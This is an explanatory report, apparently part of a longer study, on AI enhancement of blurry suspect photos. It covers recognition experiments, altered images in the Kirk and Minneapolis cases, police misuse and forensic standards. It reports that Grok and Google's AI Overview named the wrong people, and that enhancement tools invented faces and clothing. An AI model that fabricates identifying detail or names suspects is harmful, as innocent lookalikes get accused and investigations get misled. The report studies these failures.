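Even trained experts have trouble with poor images. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance images. The experts were right 94–99% of the time with the best images and 45–54% with the worst.

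### Averaging several pictures of one person

Investigators with several poor pictures of a suspect can average them much as they would video frames, even if they come from different cameras and occasions. *Search templates that incorporate within-face variation improve visual search for faces* explains that averaging reduces the effects of lighting, pose and expression, which vary between pictures, and emphasises the features that stay the same.

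Ritchie, White and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing CCTV*, tested this on 88 people, who compared a good photo with either a single image or an average of several images of one person. The researchers measured sensitivity, the ability to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of same-person pairs that viewers correctly call the same, and *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call the same. The function z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a *d*′ of 0. The last column below gives the accuracy equivalent to each *d*′ for a viewer who favours neither answer and sees equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

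| Picture compared with the good photo | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One pixelated image | 0.43 | 59% |
| Average of several pixelated images | 0.80 | 66% |
| One unpixelated image | 1.32 | 75% |
| Average of several unpixelated images | 1.44 | 76% |

Averaging the pixelated images recovered about two-fifths of the sensitivity lost to pixelation. With unpixelated images, averaging made a difference small enough to be chance. An earlier conference abstract by Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016), also titled *Enhancing CCTV*, said that averaging "rectified" the loss, a stronger claim than the later figures support. The later *Enhancing CCTV* reports that averaging pixelated images also helped software, including a commercial search system that the researchers tested with 900 everyday photos and 7,980 passport photos.

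In three experiments with identity photos, *Redesigning photo ID to improve unfamiliar face matching performance* found that viewers matched faces more accurately with an average of several photos than with a single photo, because they did better on same-person pairs. An average may therefore help a viewer recognise the right person without making it easier to reject a lookalike.

The benefit may also depend on the task. Ritchie, Mireku and Kramer (2019) had 1,999 people compare pictures with a person standing in front of them. Participants were right 79.9% of the time with one photo, 76.9% with an averaged image and 82.4% with four separate photos. The researchers concluded that neither the averaged image nor the four photos improved performance.

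Kay Ritchie, who led the 2018 study, suggests in Lab Manager's *Combining Multiple CCTV Images Could Help Catch Suspects* averaging the images when several cameras have followed a suspect along a route. If one camera had filmed someone else, the average would blend two people's faces.

### Does a sharper picture make viewers more confident?

No study appears to have tested the common and plausible assumption that a sharpened face makes viewers surer of an identification without making them more accurate. Velan and colleagues compared AI upscaling with interpolation but didn't ask respondents how sure they were, and the study in which Merino and colleagues measured certainty didn't use AI enhancement.

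In the mugshot test, reducing faces from 30 to 10 pixels lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points but certainty by only 2.3, so a confident viewer may be just guessing. The assumed effect of AI upscaling on confidence could be small, however, because viewers were already confident about the blurry pictures. If AI made a 10-pixel face feel only as clear as a 30-pixel one, certainty might rise from 77.0% to 79.3%. A crisp portrait could have a larger effect, since even the 30-pixel faces were soft. Experts might react more strongly than students, because the experts' certainty in Norell and colleagues' experiment closely followed image quality.

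Tests with wholly AI-generated faces suggest that viewers would find it difficult to recognise fabricated detail and discount it. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* describes an experiment in which typical viewers told real faces from generated ones only 50.7% of the time, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. "Super-recognisers", people with exceptional skill at recognising faces, reached 57.3% and were more often right when they felt confident. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* reports a higher accuracy of around 65%, possibly because the faces came from a different generator. However, these viewers were judging whether a face was real, which is a different task from identifying the person.

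A juror who compares a picture with the defendant has much the same task as the people in the 2019 live test, who made mistakes about one time in five when given a single photo. That test didn't include sharpened pictures.

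## Enhanced pictures in public manhunts: the Kirk shooting and later cases

On 10 September 2025 a gunman on a roof at Utah Valley University killed Charlie Kirk with a single shot. The next morning the FBI posted two blurry photos on X and asked the public to help identify a "person of interest". *FBI releases photos of person of interest* (Tucker, Richer and Bedayn, 2025) reported the release at 2:30 pm Eastern time. By 5:26 pm, *Internet detectives are misusing AI to find Charlie Kirk’s alleged shooter* (Peters, 2025) showed several sharpened versions from the replies to the FBI's post. People had apparently made some with Grok, X's chatbot, and others with tools such as ChatGPT. One, an "AI-based textual rendering", gave the man a different shirt and an enormous chin.

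Peters noted that the pictures were supposed to help find the man but were also an easy way to get likes and reposts. He thought they were unlikely to be more helpful than the FBI's photos. He did not test this, but his view agrees with Velan and colleagues' celebrity experiment, in which AI upscaling did not improve recognition overall.

### How the altered pictures spread

Laura Loomer, a far-right influencer with close ties to the White House, posted one of the FBI's stills with two AI-enhanced versions and asked whether anyone knew the man. Gizmodo pointed out that this gave her followers the impression that the enhanced versions were real pictures of him. Both enhanced versions came from software and added no evidence about who he was, even though three pictures look like better evidence than one.

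An X account called ProjectConstitu posted a crisp video of the man under the words "FBI Names PERSON OF INTEREST". The FBI had not named anyone, and the video was not the FBI's. Miller (2025), in *Fact Check*, found that the person behind the account had explained in the comments how Grok produced the video and defended it by saying it helped enhance the real photos. CBS News describes an AI-generated video, possibly the same one, that an account with more than 2 million followers posted and other users reposted thousands of times.

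The Washington County Sheriff's Office, in southern Utah, also shared one of the pictures on Facebook, calling it a "much clearer image of the suspect" than those in the media. The picture still had a Grok watermark, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reports that people shared the post more than 1,000 times.

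The office later added a note that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced, and that the enhancement might distort the glasses and shirt design and make the skin look waxy. It left the picture up. When a commenter asked why, it replied that government agencies are strongly discouraged from deleting posts. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who now heads the Future Policing Institute, told FOX 13 News that the office was probably obliged to delete this one because it directed attention to somebody other than the suspect.

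An agency has good reasons to keep a record of what it has published, but it can do that without leaving the picture on display. Adding a warning to the post also does not help people who saved the picture before the edit. The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, by contrast, withdrew its AI-altered picture.

Some of the altered pictures had a FOX 13 News logo, although the station had neither made nor distributed them. Somebody had presumably given the software a copy of the photo from the station's coverage, and the software reproduced the logo. Viewers could easily have taken the logo as a sign that journalists had checked the picture.

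### What the software changed

DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared the sheriff's picture with the FBI's photo. The skin was unnaturally smooth and had no wrinkles, the eyes were at a different level, and the cap had acquired a meaningless symbol. Atkinson (2025), in *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods*, found that AI tools had also altered the shape of the nose and lips. Several different pictures were circulating, so not all of the changes in this table appeared together:

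| Detail | In the FBI's pictures | In an altered version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt design | A US flag with what seems to be an eagle | A white patch with random shapes | PolitiFact |
| Left wrist | No watch | A watch | DW, FOX 13 News, Atkinson |
| Other person on the stairs | In front of the man, in a light shirt | Behind him, in black trousers | DW |
| Shoelaces | Apparently white | Black | FOX 13 News |
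| Face and shoulders | Narrower | Rounder | Miller |
| Footwear | Apparently sneakers | The sound of boots or hard shoes (video) | Miller |

One enhanced picture showed a man who looked much older than 22, the age of the person later charged. In another, a user asked Grok to improve the quality, and it turned the man into a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Famous people appear in many training pictures, so a model may produce a face like one of theirs when the photo shows little facial detail. That would explain the Maduro picture, though nobody outside xAI can easily check it.

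Krystyna Sikora, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, told PolitiFact that models repeat patterns and biases from their training material, and that poor training pictures lead to over-smoothed results. This accounts well for the waxy skin but doesn't fully explain why the face belonged to someone else. Many faces fit the photo, and even a model trained only on excellent portraits would have had to generate one of them.

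The changes to the clothes may have mattered as much as those to the face. Before the arrest, the FBI released six security-camera images, and only one showed the man from the front, with a cap and sunglasses covering part of his face. A friend or colleague might have recognised the flag shirt or the shoes more easily than the face, but the software redrew those too. An invented watch could also mislead someone into ruling out a friend who never wore one.

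Bueermann similarly thought that some people might hesitate to contact the police if the person they had in mind didn't match an AI picture that had been more popular online than the real one. He also expected the FBI to waste time on false leads. Both effects are plausible, but he was giving an opinion during the manhunt and had no figures. Every false lead wastes some time, while a lost caller matters only if nobody else supplies the name.

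He also rejected the comparison with a police sketch. A sketch is based on a witness's memory, which is new evidence about the person that AI upscaling doesn't have. It also looks like a drawing, so viewers are less likely to expect it to be exact. The comparison is partly fair, since a sketch also shows a face that no camera recorded and can be badly wrong.

### How the parents recognised the man in the photos

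Prosecutors later charged Tyler Robinson, whose parents lived in Washington County. According to the charging documents, quoted in States Newsroom's *Charges filed against Utah man accused of killing Charlie Kirk* (2025), his mother saw the photos law enforcement released on 11 September and "thought the shooter looked like her son". She phoned to ask where he was, and he said he had been at home sick that day and the day before. Her husband agreed that the shooter looked like their son.

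The father also thought that the rifle police had described matched one the family had given his son. The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Tyler James Robinson's parents recognized their son* (2025) reports that he asked his son for a picture of it and got no reply. The parents persuaded the accused to come home, and a family friend, a retired deputy sheriff, persuaded him to surrender. That night, 33 hours after the shooting, they all went to the parents' local sheriff's office, the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which had also shared the AI picture.

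This account comes from prosecutors, and no jury has heard it yet. If it is right, the people who knew the man best recognized him from a blurry photo, as the experiments with familiar faces would lead us to expect. His parents also checked the likeness against what he said about his movements and against the rifle, rather than treating it as proof.

This case isn't a clean comparison between the original and altered pictures, because sharpened versions were already circulating and the mother may have seen some of them too. We also can't tell whether she would have recognised her son from a picture with a different nose and mouth.

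### Doubts about the arrest

Authorities released the accused's mugshot on 12 September. The same day, a TikTok user put it beside an altered version of the FBI photo and claimed they showed two different people, with different mouths, chins, noses and lips. Similar posts appeared on X and Facebook, some of them pointing to the ears. The features often did differ, but because Grok had changed them when it altered the FBI photo.

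How much should such a mismatch count? Suppose that an AI-enhanced picture looks different from the right man's mugshot 90% of the time, and from another man's mugshot 99% of the time. A visible difference is then

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

times as probable if the police have the wrong man. Someone who began by thinking there was a 5% chance of that should raise it to about 5.5%. The percentages are invented, but the first is not absurd, given how often AI-completed faces failed to match the right person in Cooper and Farid's tests.

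Even without the AI picture, some people would have doubted that the police had the right man. If 100,000 people compared two sharp photos of the same man, and were as accurate as the students in Bindemann and colleagues' experiment, about 10,000 would conclude that the police had the wrong man. The AI picture probably increased the number of doubters, and it gave them specific features to point to.

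The case against the accused rests on more than the photo. KUER's *Investigator details surveillance of Tyler Robinson* (2026) describes the preliminary hearing in July 2026, at which prosecutors presented hours of movements recorded by campus cameras and DNA from a rifle, a towel and a screwdriver. For one item, the DNA results were 30 quintillion times more probable if the accused and his roommate had contributed than if the roommate and an unrelated stranger had.

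That figure is a likelihood ratio, like those used for face comparison, and it also needs careful interpretation. It concerns whose DNA was on the item, not who fired the shot, and a laboratory mistake is far more likely than one in 30 quintillion. The FBI's examiner stood by her work but agreed under questioning that human error was possible.

Ordinary video enhancement came up at the same hearing. Prosecutors had prepared a version of the surveillance video with zooms and highlight circles to make the man easier to follow. The defence successfully argued that the editing could bias viewers. Prosecutors returned the next day with the unaltered footage, which Judge Tony Graf admitted.

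On 1 September 2026 Graf found probable cause on all seven counts, including aggravated murder. KUER (2026) reports that he found the evidence sufficient "at this stage" to support a reasonable belief that the accused shot Kirk. That standard is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. The accused has pleaded not guilty, and Graf has set the trial for 21 June 2028, according to CBS News' *Charlie Kirk's accused killer set to stand trial for aggravated murder*.

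Potential jurors may still remember one of the altered pictures as the FBI's photo nearly three years after seeing it. The questionnaires the court will collect from them in May 2028 could include a question about this.

### Wrong names that needed no enhancement

An enhanced picture can lead people to name an innocent person, doubt a correct identification, or misread what happened. The mugshot posts are an example of the second error only if the accused turns out to be the man in the photos. Their argument was bad either way, because a face that Grok had invented couldn't rule anyone out.

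People also wrongly accused several men after Kirk's death, but the timing suggests that the altered pictures did not cause all of these accusations. PolitiFact found X users accusing a comedian on 10 September, the day before the FBI published any photos. Hoaxers have been attaching that comedian's picture to mass shootings for almost a decade.

Other accusers used genuine pictures. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) describes a user of the forum 4chan who compared the security-camera photo with a picture of a political activist in Salt Lake City and posted the result as "my guess". Atkinson traced another accusation to a real video of a student heckling Kirk with a megaphone in Oklahoma five months earlier. Somebody had flipped the video and presented the student as the suspected killer.

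Chatbots and search engines also gave wrong names, independently of any image enhancement. CBS News identified ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect. Google's AI Overview, the summary above some search results, wrongly named the last person to ask Kirk a question. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than an unknown person online. If so, a false name from a chatbot may do more harm than the same name from a stranger on 4chan.

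None of these reports links a misidentification to an enhanced picture. So the best-documented harm from the altered photos in the Kirk case is the doubt they cast on the arrest. The Minneapolis case four months later was different.

### Minneapolis and the two Steve Groves

On 7 January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He was wearing a mask, and the Department of Homeland Security refused to name him. Social media users used AI to remove the mask from pictures of him, and posts soon identified the agent as "Steve Grove" or "Steven Grove".

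PolitiFact (2026) found a real Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, who resembled the man in the AI-generated images. He told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota and didn't work for the immigration agency. According to NHPR (2026), he woke up to find his Facebook page under attack, and pointed out that he never goes by "Steve" and has about 20 inches of hair.

Another Steve Grove, the chief executive and publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, was linked to the agent only because of his name. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that the newspaper had to issue a statement denying any connection between the two. The newspaper said it believed it was the target of a coordinated disinformation campaign.

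It isn't clear how the name first came up. Someone may have searched for the AI-generated face and found the gun-shop owner. If the newspaper was right about a coordinated campaign, someone may instead have chosen the publisher's name first, and the gun-shop owner's resemblance to the picture would be partly luck. Even so, the picture would have made the accusation more convincing to anyone who looked up the name and found a similar face.

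Resemblance of this kind is weak evidence. The United States has roughly 130 million adult men. If only one in a million of them closely resembled an invented face, there would still be about 130 lookalikes, and the agent himself might not be among them. Someone searching public photos could misidentify a man after finding just one of these lookalikes.

Anyone could compare some details in the enhanced Kirk pictures, such as the flag and the bare wrist, with the original. But where a mask covered the mouth and chin, even a careful viewer comparing the two pictures couldn't have shown that the AI had drawn them wrong.

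Nobody screened the names, either. In a police appeal, a caller gives a name to an investigator, who can check it before the public hears it. In Minneapolis, the government already knew who the agent was and wasn't asking for help. People posted their guesses publicly, so the gun-shop owner was accused on his own Facebook page.

Journalists eventually identified the agent through a court filing rather than a face. Vice President JD Vance said that a car had dragged the agent in an earlier incident in June, and PolitiFact found that his description fit a federal court filing that named the officer. Anyone can check the details against the filing, which isn't possible with a generated portrait.

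An altered picture can also make people suspicious of a group without naming anyone. In July 2026, an altered image of a suspect in Tongyeong, South Korea, contributed to claims that he was foreign. Software can easily change a person's apparent origin, as PULSE did with a photo of Obama.

### Misreading what happened

Later in January, immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti. The enhanced video frame that Full Fact examined, in which an agent's head is missing, came from footage of that shooting. Enhancement software can change where people appear to be standing, where their hands are and what they are holding, and in a picture of a shooting these details matter more than identity.

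Such things are often tiny in the original. If the camera records 60 pixels per metre, a phone 7 cm wide is only about four pixels wide in the image. Software sharpening those few dark pixels could draw a phone, a wallet or part of a gun, and each would suggest a different account of the shooting. Viewers could easily tell that the missing head was an error, but they would have no similar warning that a well-drawn gun was wrong.

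The sheriff's version of the picture from the Kirk manhunt had a fault of this kind too. It added a man in black trousers behind the suspect and left out a person in a light shirt who had really been on the stairs. An investigator using it to find witnesses or an accomplice would have looked for the wrong person. The FBI had the original, so this picture was unlikely to mislead it, but people who had been on the stairs that day might have concluded that the appeal didn't concern them.

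Enhanced detail is easier to check in video than in a single photo. If enhancement makes a shape appear in someone's hand, viewers can look for it in the unaltered frames just before and after, and in footage from other cameras if there is any.

Of the three errors, naming an innocent person does the most direct harm, because that person suffers at once and may have no way to answer strangers. Doubting a correct identification does more diffuse harm. The doubts about the Kirk arrest didn't stop the prosecution, but they gave people false grounds for thinking that the police had framed or misidentified someone. Misreading an event can harm either side of a dispute, depending on whether the software invents a weapon or removes one.

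### What reports of individual cases leave unknown

We can't tell from these reports how often enhancement misleads people. As with the viral PULSE pictures, the striking failures are the ones that spread, and fact-checkers have little reason to cover a picture that was roughly right. We also don't know how many people made enhanced versions of the FBI's photos.

The number of articles is also a poor guide to how common the problem is. PolitiFact, DW, FOX 13 News and CBS News all discuss the picture that the sheriff's office shared, and Atkinson describes one with the same false watch. These five reports are good evidence of what was wrong with that picture, because several people checked it independently, but they may cover little more than one case.

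The harm to investigations is just as uncertain. The reports don't include how many tips came from people who had seen an altered picture, or how many hours officers spent on them. A count of such tips wouldn't be enough to measure the harm, because some callers would have suggested the same wrong name after seeing the original, as the 4chan user did. For that, we would need to know how many false tips the enhanced picture added and have some idea of how many correct ones it prevented.

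These failures don't show that an enhanced picture has never helped. Results in the celebrity test varied widely from face to face, so at least one enhanced suspect photo has probably been a good likeness. Successes might also be hard to find, because a caller who gives the right name doesn't need to say which version of the picture prompted the call, and the police don't need to ask.

In a convincing success, someone who knew the suspect would see the original picture without recognising him, then recognise him in the enhanced version before hearing his name elsewhere. Officers would also need independent evidence that the name was right. One such case would prove that enhancement can help, but not that it helps more often than it harms. Tip lines could collect better evidence fairly easily by asking callers which picture they had seen and recording whether the lead was correct.

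## Police practice, professional rules and the makers of the tools

During the Kirk manhunt, members of the public made the altered pictures and a sheriff's office passed one on. In other cases, officers ran the software themselves, and it matters a great deal whether anyone could check the new picture against the real person or object.

### Pictures that officers altered themselves

In January 2026, police in League City, Texas, arrested a woman accused of stealing tens of thousands of dollars' worth of beauty products. Her booking photo was blurry, so an officer redid it in Canva, a design program with AI features. The department sent the new version to the press and posted it on Facebook. Sergeant Jason Gray said the officer had only wanted to make the photo clearer (Shay, 2026, *League City police to review policies*). The department had no official rules on AI and promised to review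 its practices.

The woman had been in the jail's custody, where staff could have taken another photo. Gray said the department would retrain them to take clear ones. The National Sheriffs' Association's *Facial Recognition* advises officers taking photos in the field to stand 2 to 5 feet away and have the person face the camera with eyes forward and head level.

Face recognition searches often include arrest photos, so clear booking photos matter for more than publicity. Gray said nobody had checked this one before it went into the system. Replacing it there with the AI version could have made the problem worse, because later searches would have compared suspects with a partly invented face. Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened.

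In September 2026, the sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, didn't know who had broken into the speedway, so it couldn't take a better photo or compare the AI version with the real face. Public Radio East reports that Sheriff Drew Robinson took full responsibility for posting the picture and said the software wasn't completely reliable. His office will now use only unaltered images to identify suspects. Taken literally, this also rules out brightening a dark picture, which doesn't add detail from other people's faces. But officers can follow the rule without knowing how any of the programs work.

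The same month, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a picture of a bass guitar they had recovered. The bass was a Fender, but the picture showed the logo of Squier, Fender's cheaper brand. The Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* reports that police admitted using AI on the picture. The wrong logo looked plausible because many Squier basses have the same shape as Fender ones. In this case, anyone holding the bass could read the real name, but an owner looking for a stolen Fender could have scrolled past the picture, just as an invented watch might lead someone to rule out a friend.

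Software can alter a photo of evidence in ways an officer didn't request. In 2025 an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photo of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). In the new picture, gibberish replaced the English text on the packaging, and some items were partly hidden or missing. Police1 reports that department leaders assumed the gibberish was real because a lot of drug packaging has it. PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025) points out that the chatbot had in effect drawn a new picture.

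The sheriff's office in Saline County, Arkansas, used AI to tidy the room in another photo of a drug seizure. Putman found that the software cleared the top of a file cabinet but also visibly changed the evidence on the table (*Ark. sheriff's office acknowledges AI edits to drug bust social media photo*).

We can't calculate an error rate for faces from altered photos of a guitar and drug packaging. But police in Westbrook and Saline County had the original photos and still published the altered ones, and members of the public exposed the problem in their comments. When police upscale a blurred photo of an unknown suspect, the public has no clearer photo to compare the result with.

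Police in Leesburg, Virginia, were more careful with a grainy still of an armed robber. They knew from the still and witness statements that he wore a sweatshirt of the Ravens, an American football team, with a five on it. Kaplan reports in *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect* that they used ChatGPT to show the clothing more clearly, cropped out the face it had drawn, and said they wouldn't use the picture as evidence. Cropping removed the most dangerous part, but the software could still have got the sweatshirt wrong, as it did with the flag shirt in the Kirk case. A shop's photo of the same sweatshirt would have been safer.

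### Rules inside police departments

After its mistake, the Westbrook department stopped using AI for social media posts. New Zealand's police already had a general policy on generative AI when the bass picture appeared. According to a presentation by Andrew Chen, the policy was approved on 10 March 2025 and requires police to assess each tool separately and staff to complete online training before they get access. Under the policy, people remain accountable for how they use the results. New Zealand Police published the policy and say they will disclose approved tools where appropriate.

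Officers don't always follow the rules, as an earlier trial of the program Whisper shows. Police had approved it only for translation, but officers also used it to transcribe English recordings and to translate te reo Māori, which the trial's rules forbade. Pennington (2026), in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, reports that a detective inspector still wanted them to keep using it because fast translation had helped with serious cases, including a killing. He argued that more controls would probably make it less effective.

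Many of these breaches came before the March 2025 policy, so they aren't a fair test of it. But the same pressure exists with suspect photos, because sharpening a face takes seconds and the result looks useful straight away. New Zealand also has no general AI law. It relies on technology-neutral laws and sector-specific guidance, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *New Zealand AI in crime detection*.

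### Edited probe images before generative AI

Police added other people's features to probe images before they had generative models. Clare Garvie documented this at the New York Police Department in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), published by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology. Staff could paste closed lips from a stranger's photo found online over a suspect's open mouth, replace closed eyes with open ones in the same way, or mirror half a face to fill in the missing half.

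In 2017, a search with a poor still of a man suspected of stealing beer found no useful candidates. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so police searched with a photo of Harrelson instead of the still. They chose a man from the new candidate list and arrested him.

A face restoration model stays much closer to the photo, but any detail it fabricates also comes from other people's faces. Nobody can tell which parts of GFP-GAN's output are borrowed, whereas someone who pastes in a pair of lips knows which part is.

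Editing a probe image is still an accepted part of face recognition work. Biometric Update's *Trio of facial recognition standards are updated*, which describes an early draft of the current standard, says that some probe images need no changes but many do. It is unknown how often police now use generative tools to make these edits.

### NIST's warning and its surveillance example

In January 2026, NIST published a document on generative AI and face recognition for people who run searches and compare the results. NIST knew of no research on how widely investigators used generative AI tools. It wanted to raise awareness of the risks because the tools are easy to get and their results are compelling.

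In one example, examiners searched with a real surveillance image, and the system returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After generative software enlarged and deblurred the face, the search no longer returned that person. The software had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth.

This proves that enhancement can make a search miss the right person, but one example isn't enough to show how often that happens. NIST presumably chose it because it illustrates the risk well. The result fits the surveillance test by dos Santos and colleagues, in which GFP-GAN made searches less accurate. Their own model made searches more accurate, so another tool might have done better with NIST's image.

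NIST warns of false matches and also says that the training data can affect a person's apparent race or age. Some errors, such as twisted features, are obvious, but others are subtle and convincing, so a realistic result needs the same safeguards as a visibly flawed one.

The document allows the tools but says users should apply them with "extreme caution" and decide whether a candidate is a possible match only by comparing the candidate with the original, unedited image. This stops an examiner from matching a candidate's mouth to one the software invented, but it can't identify the right person if the search has already left him out.

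An examiner then has to reject everyone on the list. Suppose the list has 243 candidates, as in the Williams case, and the examiner correctly rejects each stranger 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of rejecting them all is

0.99²⁴³ ≈ 0.087

In the other 91% of such searches, at least one innocent person would remain as a possible match. The same would happen after an ordinary search if the right person wasn't in the database. Enhancement creates the problem when the right person would have appeared in a search with the original photo but doesn't appear in a search with the enhanced one.

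Searching with both versions would reduce that risk, but it would also turn up more unrelated people to examine. When the two searches disagree, nobody knows in advance which is right.

### The ASTM and FISWG standards

NIST's rule about the original image repeats one from ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. Its *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (E3445-24, 2024) covers the preparation of probe images. It says that manual processing may help when a photo has low resolution, heavy compression or an awkward pose, but that some photos are too poor to improve and the same change may help one recognition system and harm another.

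Under the standard, staff must keep whatever notes and audit trails their agency or the law requires. For an AI-enhanced face, a useful record would include the original file, the name and version of the software, the settings and every version produced. Otherwise nobody could tell whether an officer had used the first result or picked the most convincing of 20.

In its announcement of standard E3445, ASTM International (2024) quoted its member Lora Sims as saying that all processing should be minimal. Face restoration is hard to reconcile with that because it redraws the whole face. However, the published summary of E3445 doesn't name or forbid generative tools.

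The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) has its own guides, including one on processing probe images and another on preparing photos for comparison by an examiner. According to NIST, FISWG's standards also tell examiners to base their final opinion on the original image. Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers* says the group has more than 50 members, mostly police and intelligence organisations, along with companies that develop face recognition. These members know how the systems work in practice, but they also have an interest in keeping them in use.

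None of this guidance binds police by itself. FISWG supports OSAC, a NIST-administered body that helps develop forensic standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. OSAC endorses only its technical guidance documents and the standards on its registry. NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* lists 11 registered standards for this field, and E3445 isn't one of them. Even registered standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an agency's own policy requires them.

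The US Department of Justice strongly encourages state and local agencies to follow federal guidance and scientific standards when their face recognition systems use AI. It also says agencies should have penalties for misuse, such as revoking access for intentional misuse. Professional discipline adds little pressure because the International Association for Identification, a professional body for forensic specialists, has no certification in facial identification to withdraw.

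E3445 and NIST's document deal with face recognition searches, but the Martin County picture was used in a public appeal and the League City one to publicize an arrest. A department could follow every rule on probe images and still post an invented face on Facebook. People who see such a post can't compare it with the original unless police publish that too.

### What AI companies prohibit, and what their systems do

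General chatbot makers' rules about faces mostly concern surveillance, consent and privacy. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban face recognition databases built without people's consent, real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and the use of someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 bans tracking people without their consent and using biometric data without legally required consent. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 bans violating a person's privacy. Companies revise such rules often.

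None of those clauses deals directly with sharpening a suspect's face. OpenAI's rule on likeness comes closest, since people can easily mistake a fabricated portrait for a real photo. But if the face belongs to no real person, it is debatable whose likeness it is. Topaz Labs, which sells dedicated enhancement software, explicitly advises against forensic use.

A chatbot that refuses to name a person from a photo may still draw a clearer face. The user can then upload that portrait to a face search website, which may match the invented face to the wrong person.

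In the evidence so far, the systems often comply. ChatGPT and Gemini removed the masks from Cooper and Farid's photos of senators, and Grok completed faces with the lower half cut away. In Leesburg, police wanted an image of only an armed robber's sweatshirt, but ChatGPT also drew his face. These examples involved specific requests and versions, however, and nobody appears to have measured how often each system refuses a suspect photo. Researchers could test this by sending the same blurred faces with different explanations, such as a robbery, a missing relative and a family album, and counting the refusals and warnings.

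### Four ways to answer the request

A shop owner might upload a blurred still of the man who robbed him and ask a chatbot for a clear picture of the face. He wants to find the robber without harming anyone else. The chatbot could refuse, produce a portrait with a visible label, return several different faces, or offer only interpolation.

Refusing to enhance the still is the most direct way to protect anyone who might resemble the invented face. The shop owner loses no evidence of the robber's identity, because the enhanced picture can't contain more than the still does. But if he is refused without an explanation, he may turn to a free program such as CodeFormer, which will give him a portrait without explaining that the face is invented.

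Refusal also works badly if the company tries to recognise suspect photos without knowing why people want them enhanced. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 restoration requests involve a suspect. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 95 suspect photos and 1,998 harmless ones, many of them perhaps old family pictures. This problem arises whenever suspect photos are rare, but it is much smaller when the user explains the purpose, as the shop owner did.

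With a visible label, people can keep using the tool and viewers know that something has changed. When the Vancouver police posted a picture of seized cash and drugs labelled "made with AI", commenters objected, and the police replaced it with a cropped original. The only edit they described was removing the names of the accused, according to CTV News' *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash*. The label worked as a warning, but viewers couldn't tell from it what the software had done, because "made with AI" could describe either a deleted name or an invented face.

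Labels are also easy to miss or remove. A sheriff's office shared the Kirk picture despite its Grok watermark, and anyone can crop a label off. Hidden markers may last longer. Silk (2026), in *Fake news pages share AI image of wounded Bondi cop*, used Google's detection tool to trace a fake photo of a wounded police officer, not a suspect, to Google's own AI. But hidden markers only help if someone thinks to check for them, and by then viewers may already have a face in mind. It would be better to print a warning across the face itself that the features may not belong to the person filmed.

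When the model generates several faces, the shop owner can see the uncertainty by comparing them. If one has a narrow nose and another a broad one, he has good reason not to trust either. But the faces may still share a false feature, because they all come from the same model.

Publishing several faces would also put more people at risk. In the earlier robbery example, the photo fitted 64 men equally well. Four portraits that each matched a different one of them would have only a 1 in 16 chance of including the robber, and would always show at least three innocent men. The shop owner might also pick the portrait that looks most like someone he already suspects. Several faces can help explain why the photo can't identify the robber, but they are unsuitable as wanted posters.

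A chatbot that offers only interpolation can give the user a usable image without adding features from other people's faces. In Velan and colleagues' celebrity test, viewers recognised interpolated faces about as well as AI versions. The chatbot would need to interpolate with an ordinary resizing program, because its image model might redraw the face. It could also adjust the brightness, suggest viewing the picture at a smaller size and ask whether the user has the full video, since other frames may contain real detail.

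The drawback is that the face will still be blurry, so the shop owner may feel the chatbot has given him nothing and look for another tool. A recognition program might also have got a better result from a restored face, as happened in some of the tests with very poor photos.

The shop owner and anyone the robber might attack next have a strong claim to help. There is currently no good evidence that AI portraits bring in more correct names than the original images. If they did, withholding them would protect strangers but deny these victims help. A stranger who resembles the portrait has no say in the decision and could lose a great deal, as the gun shop owner in Missouri found when people attacked his Facebook page. An honest purpose, which the sheriff's office in Martin County also had, doesn't make the face more accurate.

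For a public appeal, interpolation with a short explanation seems the best of the four answers. Showing several faces could help if the user doesn't believe the explanation. A single labelled portrait is a poor choice because the face can circulate without its label.

The balance is different for a trained police unit that searches a database and never publishes the result. Restoration might help there if the recognition system can't read the original, and if staff search with both versions, keep full records and compare every candidate with the original. The unit would first need to know whether restoration with its own tools produces more correct matches without adding false ones. It could test this on closed cases where other evidence firmly established who was in the footage.

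## Enlarged and enhanced video in court: Rittenhouse and Puloka

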